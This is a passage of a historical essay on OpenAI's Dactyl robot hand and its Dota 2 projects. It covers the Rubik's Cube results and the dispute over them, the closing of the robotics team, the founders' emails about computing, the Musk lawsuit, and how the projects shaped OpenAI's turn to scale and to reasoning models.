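1. Training begins in a single simulation, based on measurements of the real robot.
2. The software picks one property, such as the cube's size, and sets it to the upper or lower limit of its current range. It draws the other properties at random from their own ranges.
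3. It tests the policy under these conditions. Once it has enough results, it moves the limit outwards if the policy did well and inwards if the policy did badly.
4. It repeats the process with other properties while the policy goes on learning.

In 2018 the size of the block varied by 5% in either direction, and the new procedure widened that range to about 16%. Akkaya and colleagues tested the method on the old block task, giving two policies equal training on the same system. On the robot, the policy trained with automatic randomization reached a median of 11.5, while the one trained with hand-picked ranges reached 1. A version with much more training reached 42.

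Training for the Rubik's Cube took several months on 64 GPUs and produced about 13,000 years of simulated experience. OpenAI tested the best policy ten times on a single randomly drawn scramble that required 26 quarter turns of a face. To save labour, the hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is just as hard as the reverse. It completed at least half of the sequence in six trials and all of it in two. *Solving Rubik’s Cube with a robot hand* (2019) reports these results as success rates of 60% for a scramble that takes 15 turns to undo and 20% for one that takes 26, which is more than almost all scrambles need.

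In those trials, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. When the hand relied on cameras alone, it completed half the sequence in two of ten trials and never completed all of it.

The project also produced better evidence that the policy adapted while it ran. In 10,000 simulated trials, the hand took about 5.6 seconds to turn the whole cube onto a new side the first time, and later turns eventually took about 4 seconds. When the researchers erased the policy's memory partway through, the hand slowed down again and then recovered. The real hand could still turn the cube while wearing a rubber glove, with some fingers tied together, or while a researcher prodded the cube with a toy giraffe. OpenAI did not measure how much worse it performed under these conditions.

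After the announcement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the work impressive but mischaracterized, according to *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019). His main objection was that a conventional program, the Kociemba solver, worked out how to solve the cube, and the neural networks only carried out its moves. He proposed "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning" as a better title.

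OpenAI had disclosed this in its announcement, which named Kociemba's algorithm near the top and explained in a footnote that the team was concentrating on perception and dexterity, which were still difficult for machines. The newsletter Last Week in AI's *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand* defended the company on those grounds. But the announcement also opened by describing neural networks trained "to solve the Rubik's Cube", and headlines such as MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik’s Cube* show how easily readers could misunderstand. Ordinary software can already choose the moves, so Marcus's criticism applies far more to the title than to the research.

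Marcus's complaint about the sensors was more serious, because the announcement gave the success rates of 60% and 20% but omitted that they came from the cube with sensors inside. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who led the robotics team, replied that there were results without sensors but they were weaker. When Marcus wrote that the success rate on a fully scrambled cube without sensors was zero, Zaremba answered only, "Not true Gary." The published test supports Marcus, since the hand failed all ten trials. But a hand with a 20% success rate would fail all ten trials in about one of every nine such tests, so the true rate may not have been zero.

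### Why OpenAI closed the robotics team

OpenAI decided in October 2020 to stop its robotics research. Zaremba made this public the following year in *What could make AI conscious?*, an episode of the podcast Gradient Dissent. He said the team had expected to go very far with RL and data from its own simulations. He had since come to believe that pre-training, in which a model first learns from a huge body of existing data, gives "100X cheaper IQ points". Language models could learn from text this way, but nothing comparable existed for robots. He thought models trained on video might fill the gap, but they would need far more computation than text models and might be too large to run in real time.

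Zaremba did not think the approach had failed, and said OpenAI would probably have continued if it had been a robotics company. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, a spokesperson also attributed the decision to faster progress from RL with human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their output. Asked how he would build a robotics company instead, Zaremba said he would hire many people to operate robots, record a million examples and train a model to imitate them.

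### Robotics at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI formed a new robotics team in 2024 and began a partnership with Figure, a maker of humanoid robots. The partnership ended in February 2025, the same month OpenAI started building a laboratory in San Francisco to collect robot data. By January 2026 about 100 people worked there in three shifts, according to the Chinese news report *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (凤凰网, 2026).

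In November 2026 OpenAI disbanded its stand-alone robotics team again. In *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, Shao (2026) reported that the researchers had joined the company's main research group and the hardware staff had joined its applied division. OpenAI said it wanted to speed up robotics, not abandon it. At the start of the year its researchers had expected to build on video models, but they then found that general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra could control robots directly. The company was also under pressure to cut costs. It is still developing a humanoid robot, which Sam Altman hopes to demonstrate in 2027.

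There is good evidence that general models can control robots. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, with striking results after five attempts. *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) cites an Nvidia study in which an agent running Astra succeeded at 74.8% of simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 51.0% for specialised robot models.

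O'Shei doubted that such scores would carry over to factories, partly because a large model in a distant data centre responds slowly and depends on a network connection. Dactyl's much smaller neural network ran beside the robot and chose each action in about 25 milliseconds.

Painting and simulated tasks also don't test the skill Dactyl was built to learn, controlling an object through many shifting points of contact. GPT-6 succeeded only 10% of the time in a puzzle task that required precise contact and control of force, according to another Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026). OpenAI was then advertising 27 robotics jobs, including jobs working on motors, sensors and the fast low-level controllers that would carry out a larger model's plans.

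## How the projects turned OpenAI toward large-scale computing

In February 2016, before work on OpenAI Five or Dactyl began, Ilya Sutskever thought a lack of ideas was holding AI back more than a lack of computers. By June 2017 he was telling Elon Musk, OpenAI's main donor, that nearly all progress depended on big experiments, and he used Dota 2 as his example.

Their emails became public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. To support its side of the case, OpenAI (2024) published many of them, with some passages blacked out, in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

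### From ideas to big experiments

In the 2016 exchange, Musk was surprised that researchers were taking so long to work out how machines could form concepts. Sutskever answered that several other problems remained, including transfer, and that "we lack key ideas". He wrote that computers might also be too slow, but nobody could tell. In his view, ideas came from top people, and large clusters of machines were well worth having but played "a less important role".

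On 12 June 2017 Sutskever sent Musk the first of a series of fortnightly updates, which began with computing. He estimated that 95% of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly. In the past, he wrote, a large cluster let a laboratory run many experiments at once but could not speed up any single one, so a university group could compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of GPUs and hundreds of CPUs to run an experiment 100 times larger than one machine could manage, in about the same time. The smallest cluster a laboratory needed to stay competitive had therefore grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

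Each experiment on the one-on-one version of Dota already used more than 1,000 processor cores, even with a very small network. Sutskever expected the five-on-five game to need experiments at least ten times as large, and he wanted ten times as many GPUs within two months. Musk replied the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to stop computing power from being a constraint.

A month later Sutskever argued more generally that the speed of hardware limits what researchers are likely to discover. He wrote that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. When experiments take longer, researchers struggle to keep everything in their heads, and when they take less time, researchers use a bigger model. He compared a slow computer to a particle accelerator too small to reveal how the universe works. He still thought key ideas were missing, but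 he now expected researchers to find them once they had enough hardware.

He asked to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million for the machines and $5–6 million to run them for a year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially. He believed that less than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. By November 2025, OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to computing, according to Fortune (2025), or 140 times that $10 billion. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the later one includes the machines that serve OpenAI's customers.

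In the July email, Sutskever also predicted that by July 2020 robotics would be "completely solved" and there would be convincing chatbots. Robotics is still not completely solved, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. His June update had promised a one-handed Rubik's Cube solution or a comparable trick within six months, but OpenAI did not achieve the cube solution until October 2019.

Sutskever also expected AI to solve a long-standing unproven theorem by 2020. OpenAI announced a result of that kind in May 2026, when one of its models disproved a central conjecture about the unit distance problem. The 80-year-old problem is to find how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

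He was right about the direction of progress more often than about its speed. He was also partly wrong about the route. He expected researchers to find the algorithm for AGI by experimenting in a competitive multi-agent simulation, much like Dota, but ChatGPT came out of language modelling.

### Paying for the machines

OpenAI could not afford this computing at normal prices. GeekWire, which examined more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, reported that Amazon first supplied $50 million of computing for $10 million. In 2016 OpenAI moved to Microsoft, and Altman described the new deal to Musk as a $50 million donation over three years. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026) described it as $60 million of computing for $10 million, which is also a $50 million discount.

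In June 2017 Musk asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for 10,000 servers with the latest GPUs for the Dota project. Nadella agreed to provide more discounted computing, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers quoted in PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2?* Microsoft's Azure cloud ran some of the training that summer. In *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, a 2017 Y Combinator podcast, the researcher Szymon Sidor recalled a call with Azure at three in the morning, days before the match with Dendi, because the experiment was exceeding a limit on the number of machines.

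On the evening of the win, 11 August 2017, Musk wrote to the other founders: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." OpenAI interprets "the next step" as creating a for-profit company, which could raise far more money than a charity. The founders' talks about creating one failed in September because Musk wanted a majority stake, initial control and the post of chief executive, and Brockman and Sutskever feared he would end up with sole control of AGI. Musk stopped funding OpenAI and left in February 2018.

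Altman asked Microsoft to become a partner in the five-on-five project. He estimated that the project would need about $300 million of computing at list prices, most of which OpenAI could not pay. Jason Zander, a Microsoft executive, told Nadella that the cost made the deal "a non-starter", and Google got the contract. Microsoft's managers also doubted the value of the research. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".

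Brockman hoped that the next demonstrations would make fundraising easier. In notes from 6 November 2017, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he wrote: "hypothesis: after robot hand and 5v5, totally diff world." He estimated that OpenAI would need no more than $150 million for 2018 and wrote that more money would not speed up its work at that point. This is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's urgency in July.

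Microsoft, OpenAI's most important investor, put in $1 billion in July 2019, three months after OpenAI Five beat OG. By then OpenAI had set up a company that capped its investors' profits. Dota had greatly increased OpenAI's need for money and brought it attention, but Nadella said in a deposition that OpenAI's work on large language models had persuaded him and Scott. Scott had also become worried about how far Microsoft lagged behind Google. Dota may have helped persuade Gabe Newell, the head of Valve, who gave OpenAI more than $20 million.

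### What the founders told the court

Musk's lawsuit accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission and enriching themselves. It went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. After three weeks of evidence, the nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the judge accepted their advisory verdict and dismissed the claims on 18 May. The court therefore did not rule on whose account of 2017 was right.

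Altman testified that the win over Dendi felt like proof that reinforcement learning could handle an enormously complex task, although the world reacted less than he thought it should have. He said Musk was impressed and immediately wanted to find "way more capital". Brockman testified that Musk supported a for-profit company, especially after the win (Miller, 2026, *Musk wanted OpenAI to become a for-profit, OpenAI president tells US court*). Sutskever told the jurors that progress in AI takes a big computer because "the brain is a big computer".

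The Dota victory gave OpenAI's founders a reason to act on an existing plan to form a company. On 13 July, a month before the match, Brockman reported that he, Sutskever and Musk all thought a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure. On 21 July he proposed a company for AI research and hardware, starting in 2018. These messages suggest that the discussion of a for-profit company began before the victory, although O'Brien (2026), in *Could anything but profit steer AI?*, wrote that for Sutskever it began with the victory.

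Brockman told the court that Jakub Pachocki, a researcher on the project, trained the first Dota bot on 16 processor cores. Every week the team doubled the number of cores and the bot became twice as good, according to live coverage of his testimony by Lopatto and Lawler (2026). "We kept increasing the scale, thinking this would peter out, but it never did," he said.

OpenAI can't have doubled its computing every week throughout the project. Thirteen doublings turn 16 cores into about 131,000, so at that rate it would have needed only three months to reach the 128,000 cores that OpenAI Five used in June 2018. It took more than a year. In its 2017 account of the one-on-one bot, OpenAI wrote that improvements came from every part of the system, not just hardware, including new input features and better algorithms. In later tests on OpenAI Five, larger batches sped up learning, but by a smaller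 factor than they increased computation.

### Engineers, demonstrations and unreleased code

Dota also changed who did the research. The Information reported in *The OpenAI Coder Who Spun Tech On its Head* that researchers and engineers had clashed on earlier OpenAI projects. Brockman wanted a project that would make them work together, and he worried that OpenAI would fall behind Google's DeepMind or produce research that nobody used.

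The one-on-one team had about ten people. Sidor told Y Combinator that machine learning science was "almost nonexistent" in their daily work, perhaps a few person-weeks in total. The rest was engineering. Scaling up algorithms that OpenAI already had was usually the fastest way to improve the bot, so a good engineer was more useful to the team than someone who spent months on exotic models. Pachocki's first RL bot, after a week or two of work, beat a bot that Rafal Jozefowicz had spent about three months programming by hand.

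Many bugs made the bot learn slightly less well without crashing the program, and it could take a day of training to notice them. The programmers therefore kept the code short, even if that made it less well structured, and checked it mainly by reading it. At first the team set targets such as beating a certain player by a certain date. Brockman said these were useless when missed, because nobody knew what they should have done differently. The team switched to listing the ideas it would try by the following week, and displayed the best bot's rating on the wall.

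In January 2018 Brockman told Musk, "We don't encourage paper writing." He counted only two major demonstrations of working systems in the previous five years: DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself board games, and OpenAI's own Dota bot. His plan for the next three years called for custom hardware, a massive data centre and a software team whose work would include public demonstrations. Brockman had a reason to play down papers, because he was defending OpenAI's record to Musk, who had told him that day that it was on "a path of certain failure" compared with Google. But his description fit the Dota team, which had worked towards a public match and did not publish its full technical paper until December 2019.

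OpenAI had released Gym's code for anyone to use, but it kept the Dota system's code private. Brockman testified that it did so partly because of competition. Lopatto and Lawler reported that DeepMind was working on a similar project with a different game and "had nothing" yet.

The bots' sharp improvement at the five-on-five game also made people at OpenAI worry that AGI would arrive sooner than they had expected, according to an email that PC Gamer published. Shivon Zilis, who advised OpenAI and kept Musk informed about it, sent him the email on 23 April 2018 to summarize what Altman had told her. Her account is second-hand and contains no numbers, but she wrote it two months before OpenAI Five's first public results.

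### Did Dota cause the turn to scale?

The best evidence that the projects turned OpenAI toward large-scale computing comes from statements it made years before the lawsuit. When OpenAI Five beat amateur teams in June 2018, OpenAI wrote that reinforcement learning could learn long-term planning "without fundamental advances, contrary to our own expectations", in a passage quoted in NVIDIA's *AI Learns to Play Dota 2 with Human Precision*. After the match against OG, OpenAI said it had chosen Dota because existing methods seemed unable to solve it. The team concluded that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale", and most of the research effort went into achieving it. OpenAI was raising money for computers by then and had a reason to stress the point, but its system fits the claim because the learning algorithm was still a slightly modified PPO.

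Sutskever's July 2017 email also relied on other companies' results. Google had used about 100 times the usual amount of computation to design an image classifier automatically, a job that normally takes researchers' time. Facebook had trained a large image model on 256 GPUs with almost no loss of efficiency. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000 GPUs, compared with OpenAI's 600. He also argued that the previous five years had proved the simplest ideas about neural networks right, and that they had only needed modern hardware. He had seen this as a student, when he helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off those five years of progress.

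OpenAI's language research also pointed toward large-scale computing. In April 2017 Alec Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever published a network trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. It had also learned to distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, and one of its units tracked this so well that it became known as the sentiment neuron. Brockman told Y Combinator that the effect disappeared in a slightly smaller model, and that nobody knew what a larger one would do because OpenAI could not yet run it.

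Musk was less impressed by the language work. Brockman testified that Musk called a predecessor of ChatGPT "stupid" and told its developers that children on the internet could do better, according to Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk's Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026).

In June 2018 Radford and colleagues released GPT-1. They trained it to predict the next word in thousands of books and then adapted it to tasks such as answering questions. Training took eight GPUs a month, or about 1 petaflop/s-day, compared with 770 for OpenAI Five. The language researchers had found a method that would work better at larger scale, but the Dota team had the experience of running a single experiment on thousands of machines.

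OpenAI also studied how much computing the whole field used. In *AI and Compute*, published in May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez calculated that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown more than tenfold each year and over 300,000-fold in total. Growth has since slowed, and in 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated it at four to five times a year.

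Sutskever would probably have wanted far more computers even without Dota, but the project helps explain the timing and urgency of his June 2017 request for ten times as many GPUs. He was asking partly for what the Dota team needed next, and he was writing to the donor who could pay for it.

### From Dota to reasoning models

In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI would consider its work on this kind of RL complete after one last Dota tournament, and that it was making fast progress on language. RL later became central to OpenAI's research again with reasoning models, language models trained to work through a problem step by step before answering.

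Brockman discussed the origins of reasoning models in *Greg Brockman on OpenAI's Road to AGI*, a Latent Space podcast from August 2025. According to a summary by Summify, he said that GPT-4 was capable but unreliable, and that OpenAI turned to RL so that its models could test ideas and learn from feedback, as its Dota bots had.

Some of the people who worked on the Dota project later worked on reasoning models. Pachocki, who trained the first Dota bot, is now OpenAI's chief scientist. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalled the night in mid-2023 when a project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced him OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models. He spent that night at the office with "Szymon", evidently Sidor, coming to terms with the idea that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves.

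Dota plausibly influenced the work on reasoning models, since the two shared staff and a general method, but this does not show that any particular technique carried over. They also had very different starting points, as the Dota bots began with random play and reasoning models begin as pre-trained language models.
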